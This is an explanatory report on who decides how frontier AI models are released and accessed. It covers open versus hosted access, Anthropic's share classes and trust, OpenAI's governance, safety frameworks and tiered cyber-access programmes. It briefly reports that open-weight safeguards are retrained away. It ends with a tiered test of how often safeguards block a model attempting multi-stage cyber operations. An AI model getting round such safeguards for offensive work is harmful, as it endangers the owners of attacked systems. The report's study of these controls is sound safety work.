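# Who decides how AI models are released and used, and who bears the risk

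## What does it mean to control a model's release, and to bear its risk?

The core of an AI model is its weights, a very large set of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable models, and each decides what to do with its own. It can keep a model for its own staff, sell access while keeping the weights on its servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The law governs only part of what these companies do with their models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

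Much of the possible harm falls on people with no say in these decisions, such as someone whose savings a fraudster steals with a chatbot's help. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the specialists rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they are to it and how responsible they are for dealing with it. "Affected stakeholders", meaning members of the public, consumers and employees who may never use the system, got a median of 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk and 2 or 3 for responsibility on most. Developers of general-purpose models typically got 3 or 4 for vulnerability and 4 or 5 for responsibility.

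The scores are opinions about responsibility, which the researchers defined as a blend of duty, capability and causal influence. They don't show who actually controls a given decision, so one has to look at the decisions themselves to find that out.

### The decisions

A developer makes at least five choices in releasing a model, and it can revisit some of them for as long as people use the model.

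- Whether to deploy the model at all. Deployment means putting a model to use, and use inside the company that built it counts. At the closed end of the range that Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out, only a select group within the developer even knows that the model exists. Internal use can still reach outsiders. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. She argues that the European Union's AI Act may cover such models too.
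- To whom. The answer can change over time: in 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms in between.
- With which safeguards. These include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering what goes in and out, and watching for misuse. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, several companies could not rule out from their tests that a new model would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They added safeguards and released the models.
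- On what terms: the price, the permitted uses, how much notice customers get before a change, who pays if something goes wrong.
- When to withdraw the model, from one user or from everybody. The reason may be safety, or simply that an old version costs too much to run.

An early choice can remove a later one. A developer that publishes its weights has given up the power to withdraw them.

### Three forms of access

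Solaiman distinguished six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, but three forms are enough to discuss who keeps control. With open weights, anyone can download the model. With general hosted access, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and anyone who accepts the terms can send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). With gated access, only users the developer has approved can use the model. The table assumes that a gated model is also hosted.

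| After release, can the developer... | Open weights | General hosted access | Gated access |
|---|---|---|---|
| see how people use the model? | Only through indirect traces | Yes | Yes, and it chose the users |
| change the safeguards for everyone? | No, it can only offer a new version | Yes | Yes |
| cut off one user? | No | Yes, though the user may open another account | Yes |
| withdraw the model? | No | Yes | Yes |

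A hosting developer has these powers because every request passes through its machines. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists updating safety filters, revoking access, monitoring use and shutting the system down. Providing a model this way so that the developer can enforce its policies is usually called structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Shevlane. General and gated access are not sharply distinct, since a host can also require proof of identity from ordinary customers. No host can take back what the model has already produced, so closing a user's account does not remove malicious software the model has already written for them.

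With open weights, whoever holds a copy of the model controls that copy. Developers often ship filters and similar tools alongside the weights, but anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which counts thousands of open text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Tracing a model's outputs and descendants is also hard. A developer can embed a watermark in the outputs, or a fingerprint in the weights that would identify descendants, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates both as harder to sustain once the weights are public. It suggests supplementing them with indirect evidence, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted systems. That evidence may show a developer what kind of misuse is happening, but it doesn't give the developer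 a way to stop it.

An open-weight developer still controls future versions of its model. It can release the next version under a stricter licence or not publish it at all, as *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns organisations that build on other people's models. Those organisations can go on using and retraining the copy they have, but to rebuild it with different training data they would need materials and recipes that the developer may never have published.

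The right to download a large model is of little use to someone without the machines to run it, so *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release (what a developer makes available) from access (what people can in practice use). A model also doesn't always stay in the form its developer chose. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and planned to release the weights afterwards, but somebody leaked them 12 days later. Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloadable models because an approved recipient can pass the files on. So the right-hand columns of the table are true only while the developer keeps its weights secure.

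### Leftover decisions, leftover money, leftover harm

Three terms in this subject contain the word "residual", and they're easy to confuse.

Residual control rights are the power to decide whatever no contract or law has already settled. A contract that leaves such gaps is called an incomplete contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a buyer and a farmer who agree on 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, but don't settle whether the farmer still owes the peas if a hurricane destroys the crop. The paper explains that people can't foresee every case, and that writing down and enforcing terms for the cases they do foresee costs money. If a customer's contract for a hosted model contains nothing about retiring old versions, the developer can retire one, because it runs the servers. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*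 (Rinehart, 2025) names Oliver Hart, Sanford Grossman and John Moore among the economists who worked out what gaps in contracts imply for ownership and control.

The residual claim is the right to what is left of a firm's income after everyone with a fixed claim has been paid. Suppose a developer takes in $100 million and has promised $80 million to staff, lenders and suppliers. Its owners keep $20 million. If income drops to $90 million, they keep $10 million, so a 10% fall in the firm's income halves theirs. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) calls this uncertainty about the remainder "residual risk" and the people who bear it "residual claimants".

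Safety engineers use "residual risk" differently, to mean the harm that remains possible after safeguards, which falls on someone whether or not a contract names them. This report uses their meaning from here on. The two usages come from different ideas of risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts finance, where "risk" may refer to uncertain returns, with safety engineering, where it combines the probability of harm with its severity. A common way to combine them is to multiply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the standard technical meaning of risk in many disciplines. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 100 people then counts as one expected death. If a safeguard lowers the chance to 0.2%, the residual risk is 0.2 expected deaths.

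No one has figures of that quality for AI, but the panel of Saeri and colleagues gives an idea of how much risk experts expect to remain after mitigation. On average, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if companies and governments carry on as they are, and at 12% with "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures against the risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The researchers deliberately left the measures vague, so different experts may have pictured quite different policies, and the size of the drop deserves little weight. The panel's estimates are better evidence that experts still expect a substantial risk after mitigation.

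One event can produce both kinds of loss, in very different amounts. If criminals use a model to shut down a city's water supply, the developer's owners may lose some customers and part of a year's profit, while the residents lose their water. An externality is a gain or loss that a decision causes for people outside it and that the decision-maker does not count as its own. The residents' loss is an externality unless something makes the developer answer for it. Gains can also be external. A developer that holds a model back for another month of testing loses ground to competitors, while, as Saeri and colleagues observe, the added safety mostly benefits everybody else.

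### Who decides, who benefits, who is exposed

A scheme from the ethics of risk helps to keep track of who holds which role. The philosophers Hermansson and Hansson distinguish three roles in almost any decision about risk: the decision-maker, the beneficiary and the risk-exposed. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) applies the scheme to small nuclear power plants and lists its seven questions. Three concern exposure and benefit: how far the exposed themselves gain, whether the distribution of risks and benefits is fair, and whether redistribution or compensation could make it less unfair. Another three concern exposure and decision-making: how far the exposed decide on the risk, whether they have the relevant information, and whether some of them are impossible to inform or include. The last is whether the decision-maker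 profits from other people's exposure.

One person can hold two or all three roles. Someone who rides a motorcycle for fun decides to ride, enjoys the ride and may be injured. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) includes a separate step for identifying ethically problematic combinations of roles.

Suppose a developer hosts a model, and a hospital buys access to sort referral letters by urgency. A nurse reads the letters that the model marks as urgent, and the rest wait. The developer then replaces the model with a cheaper version. The contract permits updates and doesn't specify how the model should rank letters. One letter is about a man with back pain and mentions, near the end, numbness in both legs. The new version gives it a six-week wait, though the old one would have marked it for the same day.

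No term of the contract governed the ranking, so the developer chose the new version under a residual control right. The hospital chose to use the model and to have the nurse read only part of the post. The patient made no decisions and probably doesn't know that software read his letter. He relies on the hospital to choose well on his behalf, and the hospital relies on the developer. Economists call the party who relies on another the principal and the party who acts the agent (a term unrelated to "AI agents"), so the hospital is both the patient's agent and the developer's principal.

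The developer, the hospital and the patient all benefit. If the sorting works, the patient will, on average, see a specialist sooner than under the old system. All three also bear some risk, but the developer may only lose a customer and the hospital may face a lawsuit, while the patient may lose the use of his legs, which compensation wouldn't restore. The case looks worse on the remaining questions. The patient had no information, although the hospital could easily have told him, and both decision-makers save money while he bears the worst outcome.

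The form of access changes who fills which role. If the hospital had downloaded open weights, the March update would not have changed its copy, and the hospital alone would have chosen which version to use. But the developer could not have repaired a known fault in that copy. Under gated access, the developer could have made it a condition that a nurse reads every letter. Withdrawing a model does not always protect the people exposed to its faults. Suppose the developer discovers the fault in April and shuts the model down overnight. If the hospital has by then moved its other nurses to the wards, the letters pile up unread and the man with the numb legs still has to wait.

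The people who decide whether to release a product are often not the people it might harm. Passengers don't certify aircraft, and patients don't test the drugs they take. In those industries, Saeri and colleagues note, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability connect the two groups, but they judge that the equivalents for AI are nascent or absent. That leaves open what happens when one party decides on a model's release, another profits from it, and a third is harmed.

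## Who inside an AI company decides on release, and what do they stand to lose?

Researchers and product managers propose a model's release, executives approve it, the board of directors may ask questions about it, and shareholders gain or lose money from the result. Fama and Jensen, whose 1983 paper supplied the earlier definition of residual claimants, studied how organisations divide up these jobs. They split a decision into four steps: initiating it by proposing what to do, ratifying the proposal, implementing it, and monitoring the result. They called initiating and implementing "decision management", and ratifying and monitoring "decision control".

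A baker who owns her shop can propose, approve, carry out and monitor her own decisions, because she bears the losses from her mistakes. The managers of a large listed company mostly risk other people's money. Fama and Jensen argued that such companies survive by giving management and control to different people, usually through a board that can dismiss the managers and reject their plans.

Their theory is about protecting investors. A board that meets all their requirements will stop executives from wasting shareholders' money, but it could still approve a release that enriches shareholders and harms strangers. Their scheme therefore helps identify the people who could stop a release, but whether those people would want to depends on their duties and what they personally stand to lose.

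### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has to disclose who controls it because it sells shares to the American public. It filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and amended it in November, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and against its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce this duty, so a non-shareholder harmed by a model can't, even though the directors must consider that person's interests.

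Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. In the table, "economic rights" means a claim to the company's profits and to what is left if it is sold or wound up.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public; the founders also own some | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
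| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including on directors outside the trust's group | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

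Buyers of Anthropic's Class A shares are entitled only to what is left after the company's other claimants are paid, and they have very little control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Unequal voting rights have become common. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors who can't outvote the founders can still sell, and a falling share price hurts employees who are paid partly in stock. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience.

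**Class N** shares carry the same economic rights but no votes, and they generally convert to Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund as Class N shares. The lack of votes may matter less to Amazon and Google than it seems, because both also supply Anthropic's computing power under contracts worth more than $100 billion each, which gives them other ways to influence the company.

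The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share and has five seats for trustees who have no financial interest in the company. Four people held seats in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees can elect and remove directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, from NDTV Profit, points out that the trustees can't dismiss him themselves.

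The founders control the general vote through the single Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that each of the seven has one vote on how to use it, so any four are enough in ordinary matters. If no majority of founders agrees, the share generally follows the split among Class A holders. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 consecutive days, and at its end Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing.

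**Class E** gives employees votes on a short list of matters. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as tying the number of votes almost entirely to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. Length of employment and stock ownership alone do not determine the number.

### What the founders own

The founders' financial stake is in their Class A shares, since their voting share has no economic value. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, from the November amendment, that each founder held between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares on September 30, counting certain stock options, or about 1.7 billion for all seven. Since 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, the founders together own roughly 10%, or 1.4% each.

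KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, mentions that a $1.5 trillion valuation was expected before the listing. At that valuation, one founder's shares would be worth about $21 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this equity, which would leave about $4.3 billion. If a botched release then cut the share price by a tenth, the founder would lose $430 million and still have nearly $4 billion. The charities due to receive the rest would get $1.7 billion less.

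That stake is large, and it gives the founders a reason both to avoid scandals, lawsuits and angry customers and to want successful releases. But their losses on it are limited, because a share can't fall below zero however much damage a model does to other people.

The pledge also widens the gap between the founders' votes and their financial stake. Once they had given away 80% of their shares, they would own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the general vote. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company says these votes don't depend on the founders' economic stake. This may worry an investor, since people with little money left in a company have less reason to look after it. Someone living near a power station that Claude could help to attack might find it reassuring, because founders who have given most of their wealth away would lose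 less by delaying a profitable model.

### Can the founders overrule the trust?

On paper, the trust controls the board and the founders control almost everything else that shareholders vote on. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust chooses four of the seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, however, says the trust elects only three by itself. Other shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding the majority. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control that committee.

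Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, already sits on the nominating committee, which can refuse the trust's seventh director. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on a nominating committee, but it exempts companies in which one party controls the board. KSL explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of the board, so the trust's own power allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

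This matters only if the trust and the founders disagree on a candidate. The trust can then count on the three directors it elects by itself, which leaves it one short of a majority. The founders are also one short. A seventh director already in office would be in a strong position, because the trust couldn't remove that person without the committee's agreement.

According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, with employees voting through Class E. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed in September that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The cover page of the registration statement refers only to "certain limited matters". The effect of the override depends on the voting threshold. If four founders and a bare majority of the Class E votes were enough, the trustees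 would have to consider staff opinion in every serious dispute. If it took nearly all of those votes, the override would be useful only when the trust had gone badly wrong.

Stockholders have had some check on the trustees from the start. Lawyers who helped design the trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could act as a failsafe against the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Critics objected that large investors such as Amazon and Google might use this power to get rid of a trust that cost them money. Giving those investors non-voting shares answers much of that objection. But the power to overrule the trustees has moved closer to people who work at Anthropic, who have their own reasons for wanting a release to go ahead.

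The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the registration statement and found no founder share in the first one. Anthropic added that share, Class F, later. This is an important change in Fama and Jensen's terms. The founders include the chief executive and the president, so they already manage the company's decisions, and Class F also gave them a good deal of control over the people who are supposed to check those decisions. The trust is now the main safeguard keeping the management of decisions separate from the checks on them.

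The trust's position improves once the founders have gone. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which covers the final prospectus, the trust keeps its right to appoint directors if its own share survives, while ordinary shareholders choose the other directors. KSL reports that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so a new owner could replace them only slowly.

### OpenAI, where investors and staff reversed the board

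Anthropic's investors had a particular reason to ask about all this, because OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. The nonprofit board controlled the company, and its directors had no financial stake in it and no duty to increase profits for shareholders. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

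OpenAI's directors had full decision control, meaning they could ratify and monitor decisions and dismiss executives. But they depended on the staff to implement those decisions, and nearly all the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which would have left the board with almost no employees. The people with a financial claim on the company prevailed over the directors, even though the directors had the legal right to decide.

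The case is limited evidence because the quarrel was about trust in Altman more than about any particular model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also notes that the exact dynamics remain contested three years later. Still, the case shows that directors with no financial stake in a company may be willing to act against it, and that their veto can be weak when the people whose work the company depends on reject it.

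Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing couldn't happen there. That would reassure an investor, but it might worry a member of the public who hopes that somebody could remove a reckless chief executive. Class E can be seen as another response to the events of 2023, since it gives staff a formal vote in some disputes and gives more weight to those who have promised their shares to charity. If a release succeeds, any gains on those pledged shares go to the charity instead of the employee.

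OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company, which became a public benefit corporation. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation owns a large stake in the company, about 26% at the time of the change. It therefore has both a veto over releases and a financial interest in them, even if it intends to spend the money on good causes.

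The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, allowed the change on conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must put the mission first and disregard shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can require changes to a model or halt its release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. However, many directors sit on both boards, which makes the foundation less independent of the company.

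In an interview with Fortune (2026), a commentator named Fried played down OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the foundation still has its mandate and its veto. He worried more about the stock market. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. That is a weakness, but the request would at least go to two elected or appointed officials outside the company. At Anthropic, as thezvi reads the filing, people inside the company can decide on such a change among themselves.

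### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no body like the trust or the foundation. At Alphabet, Google's parent, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with ten votes per share, which together give them just over half of all votes. Both sit on the board, but a hired chief executive runs the company. Alphabet's owners also have a smaller share of their investment at stake in AI models than Anthropic's do, because Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising.

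Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls its shareholder votes, so he can approve his own plans. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, investors can tolerate this to the extent that he bears the financial cost of his mistakes, and he owns roughly an eighth of the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised such issues at annual meetings, where the children had no say. Zuckerberg bears about an eighth of that cost, and the shareholders who wanted to act earlier bear most of the rest.

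Elon Musk has similar power over xAI, which belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in him, while Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven founders. This is a better safeguard if the founders are willing to disagree. But they left OpenAI together and have run Anthropic together for five years, which suggests that they are loyal to one another and perhaps that they seldom dissent openly.

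### Who signs off on a release

Developers have written safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities to test for, which safeguards a model needs and who decides whether to release it. Shareholders don't vote on releases, and boards rarely do.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* gave the release decision to the chief executive or someone he designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive can reject. The board can reverse his decision. This power, together with the foundation's safety committee, gives OpenAI a clearer formal veto over a single release than any of its large American competitors has.

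Under the versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to show the decision and the report behind it to the board and the trust before going ahead, but they didn't need the consent of either. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. He and the chief executive each own more than 240 million shares. Requiring a second person's approval therefore brought in no one with different financial interests, though that needn't make either man careless.

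A company's board can overrule its executives. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Six technology companies promised the White House in September 2026 that they would have a committee of this kind. Anthropic says its trustees appoint directors and advise the board and leadership on critical decisions. Bilanz writes that the trust can also stop company decisions. If so, it would mostly have to act through the directors, because the final prospectus, according to Libnanews, leaves both strategy and daily business to the board and management.

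Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), when a model came near a dangerous level of ability, the company's governance committees had to judge whether the case for its safety was adequate before general release. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. xAI's framework of the same year provided for "risk owners", each responsible for an area such as cyber attacks. At all three companies, the people who approve a release report directly or indirectly to the chief executive, who has a strong interest in the company's success.

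### A promise to pause

A rule that a company writes in advance can partly substitute for an outside veto. Anthropic tried this in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of stronger models if the company's progress outpaces its safeguards. Employees reportedly compared the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

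In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old rule had settled at least one case in advance, by requiring the company to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Now the leadership decides what to do in that case, and must judge both how dangerous the model is and how far behind the competitors are.

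There is a decent argument for the change. If one developer stops and four continue, companies that care less about safety may release the same dangerous models a few months later. The developer that paused would also lose revenue, staff and influence over how others behave. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic takes the same position in its registration statement, that slowing down has to happen across the industry and the company won't do it alone.

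If every developer adopted the new condition, only a company with a clear lead would ever have to pause. In a close race no company has one, so nobody would have to pause when a pause would be most useful. The company also decides for itself whether it is ahead. Developers can still be cautious without a fixed promise, as they were when they held back models in 2026 on their own judgment. But outsiders can no longer point to a rule and say that Anthropic has broken it.

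Anthropic's 2023 promise was weaker than the one Ulysses made. His crew had orders to ignore him if he changed his mind, whereas Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the trust. The amendments were proposed by the same executives who were uncomfortable with the policy's limits.

### Do people with nothing to gain decide better?

Anthropic says it has disinterested trustees because people who don't profit from the company are free to weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'. This is plausible, but it also means the trustees don't lose anything financially if a release goes badly.

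Suppose a release has a 98% chance of adding $20 billion to the company's value and a 2% chance of causing an accident that costs the company $100 billion and people outside it $1.5 trillion. On average, the company's owners would gain $17.6 billion, so a founder with a 1.4% stake would gain about $246 million. People outside would lose an average of $30 billion from accidents, which is more than the owners would gain, though this leaves out what users gain from the model. A trustee can expect neither a financial gain nor a loss. The trustee therefore lacks one bad reason the founder has to approve the release, but also has no financial reason to reject it, or to read a 300-page safety report closely enough to discover that the chance of an accident is 5%, not 2%.

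The trustees need other motives. Fama and Jensen thought that outside directors monitor managers well partly because they want a reputation as good monitors. Bernanke and his colleagues also have reputations to protect. But reputation only disciplines people whose conduct others can see, and Bilanz calls the trust opaque. The public would have trouble telling whether a trustee had privately warned against a release and then given way, or had never asked about it.

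Defenders of the trust can reply that nobody could have a personal stake as large as the harm from a catastrophe, so it is best to choose people of good judgment and remove their motive to gamble. Societies already do this with judges, who may not hear a case in which they have money at stake. But judges hear from both sides, while trustees hear mostly from the company, and nobody in their discussions has the job of representing the people a model might harm.

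The choice of trustees therefore matters a great deal. The trust's stated areas of expertise include AI safety, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 built their reputation in that field, and thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body and not like an AI safety body. This criticism seems fair, but a former central banker has spent years making unpopular decisions while rich and well-informed people told him he was wrong. A trustee facing an impatient company would need that experience as much as knowledge of machine learning.

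The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Head Topics that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point on issues such as AI safety. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The trust's designers wrote in 2023 that Anthropic regarded it as a kind of experiment. So far the public evidence consists mainly of appointments, and it is hard to tell from these what the trustees would do if the company stood to lose billions by delaying a release.

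Even determined trustees would have trouble stopping the release of a particular model. Executives can approve a release in an afternoon. The trustees would first have to learn of the danger, agree among themselves, and persuade the directors or replace some of them. A founder on the nominating committee might also refuse consent for the seventh seat. By then the model could have been in use for weeks. The trust is better placed to influence the next release, by choosing directors who would ask harder questions before anyone approves it.

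## Who decides who may use a model, and what can users hold the developer to?

After executives approve a model, the company still has to decide who may use it and for what. Anyone who pays and accepts the terms can use most models. Computer security is the big exception, because a model that can find a security flaw in a program can often exploit it too. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's general models block most cyber work. The blocks also stop some harmless programming, and Anthropic says it is trying to reduce these mistakes.

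### Who gets the cyber models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to about 50 organisations under the name Project Glasswing, because it wanted the defenders of important software to have a head start. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Others had to ask for access, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying the company. In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

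In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji said the Glasswing project could disrupt the partnerships through which governments and industry usually handle such threats. She asked whether AI companies should set the terms and decide whom to invite.

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, whose entry requirements are public. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Both sort applicants into tiers, and the higher tiers have fewer blocks.

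| Tier | Who may apply | Work it opens up | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Anthropic, usually within two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
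| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking fixes | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, vulnerability research | OpenAI |

Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence applicants need. An individual needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A security testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a single proof, such as a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Without one, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted report or client reference. A new firm would therefore have to obtain one such proof or wait a year. A large bank would find it easier because it probably already has the certificates and annual report.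 Glasswing's members have the least to do, because Anthropic moves them into the top tier without a new review for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion gives OpenAI a lot of discretion, since sensible reviewers could easily disagree about it. A contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee access.

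OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a launch to Daybreak customers on September 3, followed by a select group and later by ordinary subscribers. But not everyone with access can use everything Astra can do. Subscribers and individuals whom OpenAI has approved for Daybreak Blue get the model with its standard safeguards. Astra refuses fewer cyber requests only for users in organisations with Daybreak Red approval. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a more specialised model, which organisations with Red approval need further approval to use.

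A developer isn't always free to decide who may use its model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations only after the US government approved.

### After a refusal

Anthropic lets a refused applicant apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Its help page lists no appeal to anyone else. After approval, the company can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

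OpenAI has been stricter. In a thread on its user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a reply apparently from support staff told an applicant that verification "does not support retries or appeals" and that staff could not explain the result. The applicant objected that the instructions on the website for people in that position were to try again.

Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, described losing Blue access through a technical fault after more than a month, reapplying on support's advice, and failing the new check. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had a good reason to reject the second application. OpenAI admitted that its own error had disrupted some users' access and apologised, but warned them that reapplying might not restore it.

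A developer has one good reason to say little about refusals, which is that a detailed explanation would help a criminal write a better application. That justifies withholding some details from the applicant, but it hardly justifies preventing someone outside the team from reading the file in confidence. Without an outside check, reviewers will probably reject too many people, because wrongly approving a criminal may cause a scandal, while wrongly rejecting an honest researcher does them very little harm.

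### What defenders without access lose

Anthropic tested its safeguards for different access tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of ten multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each operation per tier. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

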